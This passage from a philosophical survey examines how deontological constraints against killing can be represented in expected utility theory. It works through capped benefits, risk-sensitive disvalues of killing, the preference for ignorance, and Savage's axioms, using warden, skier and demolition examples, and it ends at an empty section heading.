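If a warden counts killing as a loss of 50, each percentage point of risk lowers expected utility by half a unit, including the first point, from no risk to a slight one, and the last, from near-certain killing to certain killing. Someone who thinks that certainty is special, or that risk becomes unacceptable at some threshold, will therefore reject the premise.

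Lazar objects that Oddie and Milne give such a person no reason to accept the premise. They ask what could possibly make the same increase matter more in one place than in another, which Lazar calls "table-thumping". His objection seems fair, because the premise, though attractive, is so close to the conclusion that few people who doubt the conclusion will accept the premise.

According to Lazar, Oddie and Milne also argue that every deontologist can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Lazar thinks this is false because deontologists believe in permissions to do less than the best, and such permissions violate transitivity, as Frances Kamm's examples suggest. This objection counts against the claim about all deontologists, but it doesn't affect the premise about probability. Someone could multiply the value of every outcome by its probability and still think that people may sometimes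 choose the act with the lower total. The objection also doesn't show that a constraint is hard to represent if we leave the permissions out.

Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the Moral Dimension of Decisions*, are more cautious. They find that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but others less easily, so it is not exclusively consequentialist but not necessarily neutral between moral theories either. They also doubt that a model with the right verdicts will always capture why people hold a theory or how they think when they follow it. Lee-Stronach credits them with the suggestion that keeping a constraint should have much more value than any good one could do by violating it, which is essentially how the warden came to have a disutility of 50. Lazar criticizes them for assuming standard decision theory without argument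 and for neglecting permissions to do less than the best.

### Lazar's two theses

Lazar wants to keep what is useful in expected utility theory without relying on representation theorems or requiring that one always maximize. He keeps two theses. Ranking is the thesis that we can compare how strongly our reasons support the possible outcomes, on one or more dimensions. Linear Discounting is the thesis that we should multiply an outcome's support by its probability, so that a 0.1 chance of an outcome counts a tenth as much as the same outcome would if it were certain.

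Ranking requires reasons to be comparable, even if they don't add up in a simple way. Lazar argues for this with an example involving risk. Suppose that you can protect a national park from mining only by setting off a bomb that will kill an innocent person, and that the park's beauty and the wrong of killing are incomparable, meaning that neither outweighs the other and they aren't roughly equal. Now suppose instead that the bomb will almost certainly kill nobody. The park could plausibly outweigh a small enough risk of killing. But if it outweighed a 0.01 chance, Lazar argues, we could raise that chance until the two were about equal, and then we would know how the park compares with killing. So if two reasons are incomparable, they must remain incomparable at every probability. Since almost any choice might involve such reasons, we could hardly ever choose rationally.

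This argument works only against an extreme kind of incomparability. Suppose that killing is somewhere between half as important and a thousand times as important as the park, and that no more precise comparison is true. Then neither a certain killing nor the park outweighs the other. But the park outweighs a one in ten thousand chance of killing, which is at most a tenth as important. As we raise the chance, we reach a range where the two are incomparable, but no point where they are equal. A deontologist could therefore accept a good deal of incomparability without being paralysed by remote risks.

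Lazar's first argument for Linear Discounting is that the verdicts of the alternatives can depend on how we divide up the states of the world. Suppose a firefighter planning a controlled burn may ignore any state with a probability below 0.01. There is a 0.03 chance that the weather will turn and the fire will spread, so the firefighter has to consider it. But if we divide bad weather into ten kinds, according to wind and temperature, each with a probability of 0.003, the firefighter may ignore them all. With Linear Discounting the division makes no difference, because ten chances of 0.003 count as much as one of 0.03. Barrington's *Deontological Decision Theory* (2022) raises the same difficulty for theories that ignore improbable states.

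Not every alternative has this problem, and Lazar's other argument is more general. Expected utility multiplies a probability by a utility, so any change to one factor can be replaced by a change to the other. Suppose a killing has a utility of −50, and someone thinks that a 0.2 risk of killing should count double. They could treat the 0.2 as 0.4 or lower the utility to −100, and the product is −20 either way. Lazar proposes choosing between them by asking what motivates the change. Because probabilities represent our evidence and utilities represent what matters, if we give a risk extra weight because of what we owe to the people we endanger, the extra weight belongs in the utilities, even if the disvalue of a killing then depends on how great the risk was.

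That is a sensible way to keep the two factors apart, but it makes Linear Discounting very hard to refute, because any moral verdict that seems to conflict with it becomes a reason to change the utilities. Lazar accepts that the same verdicts are available with or without Linear Discounting, and argues that the choice depends on which approach explains them better.

Lazar does not go on to say that people must maximize expected utility. The argument uses three judgements about runaway trolleys. You may divert a trolley from ten people towards two. If two trolleys are out of control and you can stop only one, you may save your son instead of ten strangers. But you may not save your son by diverting a trolley towards two people. If a single number measured importance, saving ten would outweigh killing two and saving your son would outweigh saving ten, so saving your son would outweigh killing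 two, which contradicts the third judgement. Lazar concludes that reasons have two kinds of strength. The reason to save ten people has more power to justify an act than the reason not to kill two, but less power to require you to let your son die.

Under one of Lazar's rules, an act is permissible if no alternative is expectedly better, or if each expectedly better alternative either would require an unreasonable sacrifice from the agent or would be better only because it benefits the agent. The rule still compares acts by expected utility, and the constraint enters that comparison as a reason that applies with special force to the agent's own killings. Lazar thinks constraints would be fairly easy to accommodate even if people did have to maximize expected utility.

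### Capping the benefits

An absolute constraint is harder to encode than the warden's threshold constraint, since a finite disutility larger than 50 would only raise the threshold. An infinite disutility would remove the threshold, but it would also make any chance of the outcome, however small, infinitely bad.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that almost any act has some chance of breaking a promise that one made long ago and has forgotten. If an absolutist rule against promise-breaking forbade every risk of a violation, it would therefore forbid nearly everything. If it applied only when a violation was certain, it would hardly ever apply. The same problem arises for a rule against punishing the innocent. If it forbids every risk, courts may never convict anyone, and if it applies only when the defendant is certainly innocent, it has no force in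 any actual trial.

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) argue that absolutists can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. The method Lee-Stronach calls Bounded Moral Value limits the total value of the benefits instead of making the killing infinitely bad. As more people benefit, each further benefit adds less, so the total approaches but never reaches a limit, which is smaller than the disvalue of violating the constraint.

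Suppose the limit is 100 and killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. One formula with this shape sets the value of saving *n* people at 100(1 − e^(−*n*/10)). An act that saves *n* people and has probability *p* of killing an innocent person is better than doing nothing if this value exceeds 1,000*p*.

| People saved | Value | Risk below which the act is better than doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
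| 1 | 9.5 | 0.0095 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 0.086 |
| 50 | 99.3 | 0.099 |

The risk of killing must be below 0.1, however many people the act would save. An act that is certain to kill always scores below −900, so the constraint is absolute under certainty. Because every utility is finite, the model satisfies the continuity axiom, and the agent still accepts small risks for large enough benefits. Rival models, such as one that ranks acts by expected wrongdoing first and uses benefits only to break ties, give up ordinary expected utility.

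The cap has odd effects in choices where no one is in danger of being killed. Suppose you can either save a hundred people for certain or take a 99.99 percent chance of saving a million. Saving the hundred has a value of 99.995, and the gamble has an expected value of 99.99, so you should save the hundred. This happens because the cap makes saving a million people worth hardly more than saving a hundred.

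We could try to avoid this by capping benefits only in outcomes where the agent has killed an innocent person. Lee-Stronach's defence of the cap might seem to favour this, since it holds that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong, much as Kant thought that happiness is good only on the condition of a good will. If you torture a child to make other people happy, their happiness does little or nothing to count in favour of your act. But a cap that applied only after a killing would leave the agent free to run enormous risks of killing. Suppose each life saved counts as 1, without limit, when no innocent person dies. An act that saves 100,000 people but has a 0.99 chance of killing an innocent person then has an expected utility of at least 0.01 × 100,000 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 10. The agent should perform it, although the same agent would never perform an act that was certain to kill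 an innocent person.

Lee-Stronach's own formulation limits benefits when they compete with considerations of right and wrong. We could take this to mean that the cap applies whenever an act risks a violation. The cap would then not apply to the sure rescue or the gamble if neither carried any such risk. But Huemer's point about forgotten promises suggests that few acts are free of it, so the cap would apply to almost all of them.

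### Two skiers

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, put a different kind of pressure on absolutism. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting the skier. You aren't sure whether the skier is doing it on purpose. Assume that you may kill someone who intentionally threatens others' lives, but that a skier who doesn't mean to cause the avalanche is innocent, and that killing the innocent is absolutely wrong. (As Huemer points out, many absolutists would deny that the skier's intentions matter in this way.)

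Now suppose two skiers each threaten a different group of ten. If you may shoot someone whenever the chance of killing an innocent person is below some threshold, each shot may be permissible even though the chance that at least one skier is innocent is above the threshold. It seems that you may shoot each of them but not both.

The capped utilities have no such threshold, but they lead to much the same conflict. Suppose each skier has a 0.06 chance of being innocent.

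| | Value of the lives saved | Expected disvalue of killing the innocent | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot one | 63.2 | 60 | 3.2 |
| Shoot both | 86.5 | 120 | −33.5 |

Either shot alone is better than doing nothing, but both together are much worse, because the second ten people add only about 23 to the value of the lives saved, while the second shot subtracts another 60. Counting only whether an innocent person dies, and not how many, would hardly help. If the skiers' intentions are independent, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or about 0.116, and shooting both still scores about −30.

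Strictly speaking, this agent is consistent. Huemer's principle, which the threshold view violates, says that if it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. An agent with capped utilities doesn't violate this principle, because shooting one skier is appropriate only if the agent doesn't shoot the other. The agent should shoot exactly one and let the other kill ten people. This seems hard to justify to those ten, since the case for saving them would have been strong enough if there had been no one else to save.

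Huemer considers a similar reply for the threshold view, that an earlier risk can make a later one impermissible. If only the agent's own risks count, a jury that has already convicted someone who had a 4 percent chance of being innocent might need to be 99 percent sure of the next defendant's guilt, where another jury would need only 95 percent. If everyone's risks count, the standard of proof must rise with every trial held anywhere. Capped utilities raise the same question about whose rescues count. If people counted only the lives they saved themselves, two people with one rifle each could both shoot, but one person with two rifles could not fire both. An agent who had already saved fifty people could accept only a 0.0004 risk to save another ten.

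The problem remains even if each risk is tiny. Suppose each skier has only a 0.001 chance of being innocent. One shot scores about 62. Two hundred shots, each saving a different group of ten, would save two thousand people and kill 0.2 innocent people on average, but their combined score is about −100. In general, if the badness of killings adds up and the value of benefits has a limit, enough repetitions of any risky act will be worse than doing nothing, even if the act is worth performing once.

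In *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008) respond to Jackson and Smith that constraints protect individual people, so we shouldn't add up the risks to different people and treat the total as if it fell on someone. If each skier is likely enough to be guilty, then neither has a complaint, and you may shoot both. Huemer objects to one version of this view, on which no one may face more than a 10 percent risk of having their rights violated. This version would permit a soldier to end a war by destroying one of ten cities at random, since each innocent inhabitant has only a 10 percent chance of dying, but forbid him to end it by shooting one man with a 10.1 percent chance of being innocent.

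An expected-utility maximizer could borrow the individualist idea without any threshold, by capping the benefits of each shot separately. Shooting both skiers would then score 3.2 + 3.2 = 6.4, and the random destruction of a city would remain terrible because the killings still add up. But the total benefits would have no limit. Suppose a single switch would shoot twenty skiers, each with a 0.001 chance of being innocent, and one person who is certainly innocent. The skiers contribute about 1,244 and the innocent person's death subtracts at most 1,000, so on this view you should press the switch. The constraint is then no longer absolute, because the benefits of enough acceptably risky shots can outweigh a certain killing.

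The simplest way to avoid the conflict is to remove the cap. If every life saved counts as 7, shooting one skier scores 70 − 60 = 10 and shooting both scores 140 − 120 = 20. When benefits and killings both add up, two independent acts that are each better than doing nothing are always better than doing nothing when combined. But then saving 143 people is worth 1,001, which is enough to justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person.

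No other choice of finite numbers would make the constraint absolute. Lee-Stronach proves that a theory cannot combine an absolute constraint with maximizing expected value if each moral consideration contributes independently of the others. However bad a killing is, enough independent benefits will outweigh it. Huemer accepts a finite weight like the warden's, as long as it is large enough that only extreme circumstances would justify a violation. Some deontologists will want an absolute constraint, but Huemer doubts that any evidence favors one over a constraint that gives way only in such circumstances.

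## Counting the violation as bad, or the risk of it

A warden who assigns a disutility of 50 to "killed by me" treats a 0.2 risk of killing someone as an expected loss of 10. This averages a 0.8 chance of no loss with a 0.2 chance of losing 50 because someone dies. Another warden might think that endangering the person in the channel is wrong in itself, and subtract 10 for doing so whether or not the person dies. At this level of risk the two wardens make the same choice, but they disagree about what counts against closing the gate.

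### Where the cost falls

Let *p* be the probability, when the agent acts, that the act will violate the constraint. There are three simple ways to penalize the act.

| | Cost if the violation occurs | Cost if it does not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disvalue | K | 0 | *p*K |
| Disvalue of the risk | R(*p*) | R(*p*) | R(*p*) |
| Growing disvalue | K(*p*) | 0 | *p*K(*p*) |

The fixed disvalue and the growing disvalue, K(*p*), are both violation-based, since an agent incurs them only by actually violating the constraint. K(*p*) is larger the more likely the violation was. R(*p*) is risk-based, so the agent incurs it whether or not it violates the constraint.

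Lazar's *Risky Killing* (2017) describes a demolition worker, Allie, who is about to blow up a building for commercial reasons. In one version, someone has checked the building, it is quiet, and the probability that anyone is inside is 0.01. In the other, Allie hears a voice, which might be a television, and the probability is 0.8. Both times she goes ahead and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside through no fault of his own. We can add two versions in which nobody dies and compare how bad the four versions are, taking K = 50, R(*p*) = 50*p* and K(*p*) = 25 + 25*p*.

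| | Fixed disvalue | Disvalue of the risk | Growing disvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, nobody dies | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Careful, Bruce dies | 50 | 0.5 | 25.25 |
| Reckless, nobody dies | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Reckless, Bruce dies | 50 | 40 | 45 |

If killing has a fixed disvalue, the careful Allie who kills by bad luck has done as badly as the reckless Allie who kills, and the reckless Allie who hurts nobody has done nothing bad. If the disvalue attaches to the risk instead, luck makes no difference. Recklessness is then bad even when it hurts nobody, but the careful Allie has done no worse if she kills Bruce than if she doesn't, which is strange if the constraint is against killing. The growing disvalue distinguishes the two killings but still doesn't count recklessness as bad when it hurts nobody.

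These are judgements about what Allie has done once we know how it turned out. When she is deciding, only the expected disvalue matters, and it is the same at every probability *p* whether she assigns a disvalue of 50 to the violation or 50*p* to the risk of it, so none of her choices could show which of the two she accepts.

### Why a riskier killing might be worse

Lazar defends the growing disvalue with the principle that, other things equal, an act that kills an innocent person is objectively worse the more likely it was, when the agent acted, to kill an innocent person. Most philosophers would say that Allie is more to blame at 0.8 than at 0.01, or that only the riskier act was wrong given what she believed, but that the killings were equally bad. Lazar (2015) had already applied a version of the principle to war, arguing that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers partly because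 civilians are much more likely to be innocent.

One argument in *Risky Killing* is that a violation of someone's rights is worse the more disrespectful it is, and a riskier act shows more contempt for the potential victim's life. Suppose the demolition brings a profit worth B, and not killing an innocent person is worth V. If Allie goes ahead with a 0.8 risk of killing Bruce, she treats B as worth at least 0.8V, so she values not killing someone at no more than 1.25 times the profit. If she goes ahead with a 0.01 risk, she could value not killing someone at up to a hundred times the profit.

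The other argument concerns security, by which Lazar means avoiding wrongful harm reliably rather than by luck. By going ahead at 0.8, Allie shows that she would also have gone ahead at any lower probability. So there are more ways things could have gone in which she would have killed Bruce, and his survival depended more on luck.

A critic may reply that these arguments show only how much to blame Allie. Lazar answers that an act can be disrespectful even when the agent is not to blame for it. If someone secretly gives Allie a drug that makes her reckless, she is probably blameless for going ahead at 0.8, though the act is as disrespectful as before. This example is awkward for him because the argument from disrespect depends on Allie's desires being her own, and we can infer little about how she values Bruce from a choice she makes while drugged. The argument from security is safer here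 because it concerns an additional harm to Bruce rather than a fault in Allie.

Lazar illustrates the effect on expected value with a choice between two targets. C is innocent with probability 0.5, and B with probability 0.9. A target who isn't innocent is a threat and may permissibly be killed. If killing an innocent person has a disvalue of 50 + 50*p*, where *p* is the probability of innocence, then the expected disvalue is 0.5 × 75 = 37.5 for killing C and 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 for killing B. With a fixed disvalue of 100, the figures would be 50 and 90. C is the better target either way, but an objective worth 40 would justify killing C only if the disvalue grows with *p*.

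### People who escape the risk

Lazar's full view is more complicated than K(*p*). If Allie exposes Charlie to the same risk as Bruce and Charlie survives, Lazar thinks she has damaged both men's security, although she has violated only Bruce's right to life. Similarly, someone who plays Russian roulette with another person's head wrongs that person more by loading three bullets than by loading one, even if the gun doesn't fire. Imposing the risk must therefore count as bad even when nobody dies, which adds an element of R(*p*).

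This element can't always apply. Suppose Allie thinks there is a 0.8 probability that someone is in the building, but nobody could have been there. Lazar says she is blameworthy but has wronged no one. So "nobody dies" covers two outcomes that Lazar treats differently, one in which somebody escaped and one in which nobody was ever in danger.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a risk that harms no one can violate a right. John Oberdiek argues that autonomy grounds a right against risk. Lazar finds it plausible that Bruce has a right to security, but thinks it simpler to speak of his interest in being secure, since the right would rest on that interest anyway. Such a right faces the difficulty that Huemer raised for absolutist rules, because almost every act endangers someone a little.

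One response is to define acceptable risk without using a number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Contractualists, who ask which rules nobody could reasonably reject, divide over the same problem. If they consider everyone's prospects in advance, being able to drive seems to justify a tiny risk of death in traffic, but if they consider how things turn out, they must justify the rule to the few people who die.

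Under Hansson's principle, how bad a risk is depends on more than *p*. A careful commuter and a burglar driving away from a robbery may endanger a pedestrian equally, but only the commuter does so as part of a system that benefits the pedestrian. Lazar similarly holds that imposing the risks of ordinary careful driving shows no disrespect, because we would all consent to them. Someone who accepts this can still use R(*p*) if the outcome also includes the reason for taking the risk.

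### Pruss's one percent

The choice depends less on whether the badness is assigned to the violation or to the risk of it than on how quickly that badness rises with *p*. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing deontology*, imagines someone who should not violate a certain kind of constraint even to save a million lives. This person can save ten thousand lives by an act that is probably permissible, but a few morally sensitive people believe that such a constraint forbids it, so the person sees a 1 percent chance that it does. If a violation is worse than a million deaths, then a 1 percent chance of one is worse than ten thousand deaths, so the person must let the ten thousand die.

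Pruss finds this very implausible. We can understand a person of principle who refuses to do something clearly forbidden, but not one who lets ten thousand people die because of a 1 percent doubt. The doubt here is about morality, but the arithmetic would be the same for a 1 percent risk of killing an innocent person.

One could object that a million lives need not be worth a hundred times as much as ten thousand. Pruss therefore offers a variant in which it doesn't matter how the value of lives adds up. A bomb has a 1 percent chance of working and killing a million people, and the only way to disarm it has an independent 1 percent chance of violating a constraint. If saving a million lives has a value of 100 and a violation has a disvalue of 1,000, disarming the bomb gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 and loses 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Capping the value of lives saved therefore gives the verdict that Pruss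 rejects, that one should not disarm the bomb. So does any fixed disvalue greater than the value of a million lives, because the two probabilities are equal.

The conclusion reverses if the badness of a risk rises faster than its probability. Suppose a risk *p* of a violation is as bad as 2,000,000*p*² deaths. A sure violation is then as bad as two million deaths, and the 1 percent risk is only as bad as 200. The agent should save the ten thousand and disarm the bomb, but would still refuse a sure violation to save a million.

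A defender of the fixed disvalue could question the verdict on the bomb by supposing that disarming it violates the constraint exactly when the bomb works. Disarming it then has a 99 percent chance of changing nothing important and a 1 percent chance of making the trade that the agent refuses under certainty. Leaving the bomb alone now seems much more reasonable. Yet an agent who assigns a disvalue of 2,000,000*p*² to a risk *p* of violation should still disarm it, since the risk is still 1 percent.

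Pruss suspects that constraints forbid setting one's will against a basic good such as innocent life, and that a person does this when a violation is very likely but not when it is improbable. If so, the badness assigned to the act should jump at some probability in between rather than rise smoothly. Tenenbaum (2017) goes further in *Action, Deontology, and Risk* and denies that deontologists should multiply values by probabilities at all. In his view, constraints apply to intentional acts, and risk changes which act someone performs. Driving a truck through farmland where children might be playing is a different act from killing a child, so we should not treat it as a killing weighted by its probability.

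Tenenbaum agrees that probabilities matter. A driver who may not cross the farmland to sell wheat certainly may not do so in the school holidays, when more children are around. A driver bringing food to a famine may have to cross at harvest time, when a strict rule keeps the children away. But these judgements show only that a greater risk never makes an act easier to justify. Any penalty that rises with *p* satisfies this condition, whether or not it is proportional to *p*.

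### An outcome that includes its own probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, in orthodox expected utility theory, the utility of an act in a given state does not depend on that state's probability. R(*p*) and K(*p*) seem to violate this rule. We can restore it only by making the probability part of the outcome, as in "I killed someone after running a 0.2 risk of doing so". A critic will say that the probability then counts twice, because it both weights the outcome and is part of it.

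Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, examine the idea behind the rule, which is that once you know whether something happened, how likely it was should not matter to you. They call this idea Chance Neutrality. If you drive home and find that one of your wheels was so loose that only luck kept it on, Chance Neutrality implies that there is nothing bad about having run this risk, because there was no accident.

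Stefánsson and Bradley reject this as a requirement of rationality. In one of their examples, Bob's father has a watch to give away and wants to give it to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't particularly want the watch, but he is outraged by the plan. When his father tosses a coin for it instead, Bob is satisfied. He thinks it is far worse to miss out without a chance than to miss out after a fair toss.

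They also have a formal argument against Chance Neutrality, which, together with the principle that our degrees of belief should match the chances we know, implies that one must value lotteries by their expected utility. Stefánsson and Bradley think rational people may value lotteries differently, so they conclude that rational people may care about past chances. This gives anyone who already accepts expected utility for ordinary prizes no reason to give up Chance Neutrality. Bob's attitude is better evidence, but it doesn't quite establish what Lazar needs, because Stefánsson and Bradley are concerned with objective chances and Lazar with the agent's own sincere beliefs.

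Paul Weirich defends expected utility theory by including risks in outcomes. In *Risk's place in decision rules* (2001), he argues that the theory can take proper account of risk if we interpret an option's possible outcomes comprehensively. In *Risk as a Consequence* (2016), he defines a relevant consequence as an event that the agent cares about. A broad evaluation of an option takes the agent's perspective in the world that the option would produce. In that world the agent has run the risk even if no harm came of it, so his view most directly supports R(*p*). It would also support K(*p*) for someone who cares about the risk only when a person dies.

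But if an option's own risk can count as one of its consequences, the earlier worry returns that the theory excludes nothing. Weirich argues that whether to count consequences narrowly or broadly depends on whether an evaluation uses only the agent's preferences, or also probabilities and utilities defined independently of them. Those who accept such independent utilities, unlike constructivists, can answer the worry. If someone's aversion to a risk has a definite strength apart from their choices, they can fail to maximize expected utility by giving it too much or too little weight when they choose.

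### Every attitude to risk fits

The charge of triviality has a precise form. Let *f*(*p*) be the cost that someone's choices assign to a risk *p* of violating the constraint. It can have any shape at all, as long as *f*(0) = 0, so that an act with no risk of violation costs nothing. For every *p* above 0, set

K(*p*) = *f*(*p*)/*p*.

The expected disvalue is then *p* × K(*p*) = *p* × *f*(*p*)/*p* = *f*(*p*). So an agent who obeys Linear Discounting can have any attitude to risk. Setting R(*p*) = *f*(*p*) reproduces the same choices even more easily.

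| Attitude | *f*(*p*) | K(*p*) | Disvalue of a killing at *p* = 0.01 | Disvalue of a killing at *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 50*p* | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Lenient about small risks | 50*p*² | 50*p* | 0.5 | 50 |
| Strict about small risks | 50√*p* | 50/√*p* | 500 | 50 |

The same device works for Lara Buchak's theory, a rival to expected utility in which agents may weight outcomes by a function of their probabilities. *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, a 2014 blog post, shows how to redescribe an agent who gives a weight of *r*(*p*) to a gamble's best outcome, where *p* is that outcome's probability. Multiplying the outcome's utility by *r*(*p*)/*p* turns the agent into an expected-utility maximizer. But if every outcome includes the act that produced it, and we can assign outcomes any utility, a great many combinations of probabilities and utilities will fit the same choices.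 The post's solution is to fix in advance how the utility of a prize from a gamble relates to the utility of the same prize for certain.

A moral theory could restrict K(*p*) similarly. On Lazar's principle, a riskier killing is worse, so K(*p*) must rise with *p*. This excludes the strict attitude in the table, which would make killing someone through a freak accident ten times as bad as killing someone knowingly. It also excludes the earlier warden who closed the gate at a risk of 0.2 but not at 0.05, because the disvalue that warden assigns to a killing would have to fall as the risk increased. The restriction comes from the moral claim about killing, not from expected utility theory.

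The lenient attitude satisfies the principle but has its own difficulties. Lazar suggests that when it is uncertain whether an act will be lethal, its wrongfulness is roughly proportionate to the probability that it will be. Taken literally, this gives K(*p*) = 50*p*. A killing at a risk of 0.01 would then count for only 0.5, less than the value of saving one life. A minimum disvalue for every killing, as in 25 + 25*p*, would avoid this. But any attitude of this type lowers the total expected disvalue when a risk is divided into parts. If K(*p*) = 50*p*, an act's expected disvalue is 50*p*². One act with a 0.2 risk of killing then has an expected disvalue of 2, while twenty acts with a 0.01 risk each have a total of only 0.1, although both kill 0.2 people on average.

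### Preferring not to know

The penalty function also affects whether an agent wants to find out what an act will do. Suppose a warden can save 45 people by closing the gate, with a 0.2 risk of killing someone in the channel, and the penalty for a risk *p* is 50*p*². Closing the gate scores 45 − 50 × 0.2² = 43.

Suppose the warden can first run a free and perfect test that shows whether anyone is in the channel. If nobody is (probability 0.8), the warden closes the gate and scores 45. If somebody is, closing it would score 45 − 50 = −5, so the warden leaves it open and scores 0. The expected score with the test is 0.8 × 45 = 36. The warden should therefore refuse the test, and would even give up something worth nearly seven lives to avoid it.

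| | Close without testing | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 50*p*² | 43 | 36 |
| Fixed disvalue of 50 | 35 | 36 |

With a fixed disvalue, the test can't lower expected utility. A warden who tested and then closed the gate regardless would score 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × (−5) = 35, the same as without the test, and the option of leaving the gate open adds 1. With the growing disvalue, the test changes how bad the killing would be, from 10 when the risk is 0.2 to 50 when someone is known to be there. The test therefore lowers expected utility by 0.2 × 40 = 8, and the option of leaving the gate open restores 1 of that.

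In general, if K(*p*) rises with the risk, the warden avoids the test whenever more than K(*p*) lives (here, ten) are at stake. Setting a minimum disvalue for every killing reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In Lazar's two-target example, killing C to achieve an objective worth 80 scores 80 − 37.5 = 42.5, while finding out first whether C is innocent scores only 0.5 × 80 = 40.

If K(*p*) falls as the risk rises, the opposite happens. With a penalty of 50√*p*, a risk of 0.2 and 60 lives at stake, closing the gate without a test scores about 37.6. A warden who tests first will close the gate whatever the result, and has an expected score of 60 − 0.2 × 50 = 50. This warden therefore places a high value on information that could not change the decision. Only a disvalue that stays the same at every level of risk avoids both results.

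A defender of the growing disvalue might accept the preference for ignorance. Without the test, the warden saves 45 people and kills 0.2 on average. With it, the warden saves 36 on average and kills nobody. Most people whose lives are at stake would want the warden not to look, and it may be a feature of constraints that knowledge can stop us from doing good. But the person in the channel would be safe if the warden looked. Refusing a free test so as to be able to close the gate seems a clear case of the indifference to a victim that made riskier killings worse.

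This suggests adding a penalty for deliberate ignorance. Any penalty above 7 would make the warden take the test. This fits Lazar's argument from disrespect, but the outcome must now include the test that the warden declined as well as the risk. It must also include how burdensome the test would have been, since it is not disrespectful to decline a test that takes a week while people drown.

The defender could instead change which probability counts. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar uses the agent's actual beliefs, as long as they are sincere and sane. If Allie hears a human cry in central London and stupidly but honestly takes it for a bushbaby, her killing of Bruce is less grave than if she had recognized the cry as human. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar suggests that what one may do depends on the probabilities one would have after doing the morally appropriate research. The warden could then not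 rely on the figure of 0.2 if running the test was appropriate. But Lazar recognizes that this may be circular, because we need a way to decide how much research is appropriate. The warden can't decide by calculating the test's expected value with the growing disvalue, since that value is −7.

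## Acts inside outcomes in the theories of Savage and Jeffrey

So far we have assumed the warden's numbers, a risk of 0.2 and a disutility of 50. Savage's theorem is the best-known way to derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. But it requires preferences about many acts that nobody could perform, and if outcomes include the agent's own acts, some of those acts are contradictory. Jeffrey's theory avoids these contradictions, but it determines probabilities and utilities less precisely from an agent's preferences.

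### Savage's acts

In Savage's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable stroll" to dry weather. The agent must have preferences over all such functions, including ones the agent could never perform. Some of them are constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. One constant act yields a miserable wet stroll even if it doesn't rain. Savage needs constant acts because he defines a preference between two outcomes as a preference between the constant acts that yield them.

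The preferences must be complete and transitive. Two of Savage's other axioms matter most here.

- The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent should compare them only by their outcomes in the remaining states.
- State neutrality, also called state independence: an agent who prefers one outcome to another should prefer it in every state that the agent considers possible.

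Savage derives probabilities from preferences between bets. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows presumably thinks rain more likely than snow, and a further axiom ensures that this preference doesn't depend on the prize. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all his axioms maximizes expected utility relative to exactly one probability function and a utility function that is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

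The axioms are plausible only if we describe outcomes in detail. Lemonade is better than cocoa on a hot day and worse on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" violates state neutrality and has to become "I drink lemonade in hot weather". The sure-thing principle requires even more detail, because an outcome has to include what would have happened in another state if the agent cares about that. For someone who accepts a constraint against killing, "a person in the channel dies" has to include whether the warden killed that person.

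### Nine acts at the flood gate

Suppose that five lives are at stake, and that the two states are, as before, that closing the gate would kill someone and that it wouldn't. We can distinguish three outcomes:

- Killing: five people live and I kill one by closing the gate (utility −45).
- Safe rescue: five people live and I close the gate without killing anyone (utility 5).
- Drowning: five people drown and I leave the gate open (utility 0).

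There are nine ways to assign these outcomes to the two states, and Savage requires preferences over all nine.

| If closing would kill | If closing would not kill | Corresponding act |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | Safe rescue | Close the gate |
| Drowning | Drowning | Leave the gate open |
| Drowning | Safe rescue | Find out, and close only if it is safe |
| Killing | Drowning | Find out, and close only if it would kill |
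| Killing | Killing | None |
| Drowning | Killing | None |
| Safe rescue | Killing | None |
| Safe rescue | Safe rescue | None |
| Safe rescue | Drowning | None |

Five of the nine functions are impossible because they would require the warden to kill someone by closing the gate when closing it would kill nobody, or to close it harmlessly when closing it would kill someone. Describing the outcomes in more detail increases the number of impossible functions. If the description of the drowning also includes whether closing the gate would have killed someone, there are four outcomes and sixteen functions, but still only four possible acts.

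Savage assumes that the agent has preferences over every function from states to outcomes, which John Broome calls the rectangular field assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more detailed outcomes make state neutrality more plausible but the rectangular field assumption less plausible.

Broome also worries about preferences that no choice could reveal. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. These preferences seem intransitive. But Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay home when he could go mountaineering, so we could treat staying home after turning down Rome as a separate outcome. To be consistent, Maurice must then prefer that outcome to mountaineering. Nobody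 can offer him this choice, because if he stays home when the alternative is mountaineering, he has turned down mountaineering, not Rome. Broome argues that unless rationality also requires indifference between some outcomes, it doesn't restrict practical preferences (those between things one could actually choose between) at all.

### Imagining the impossible

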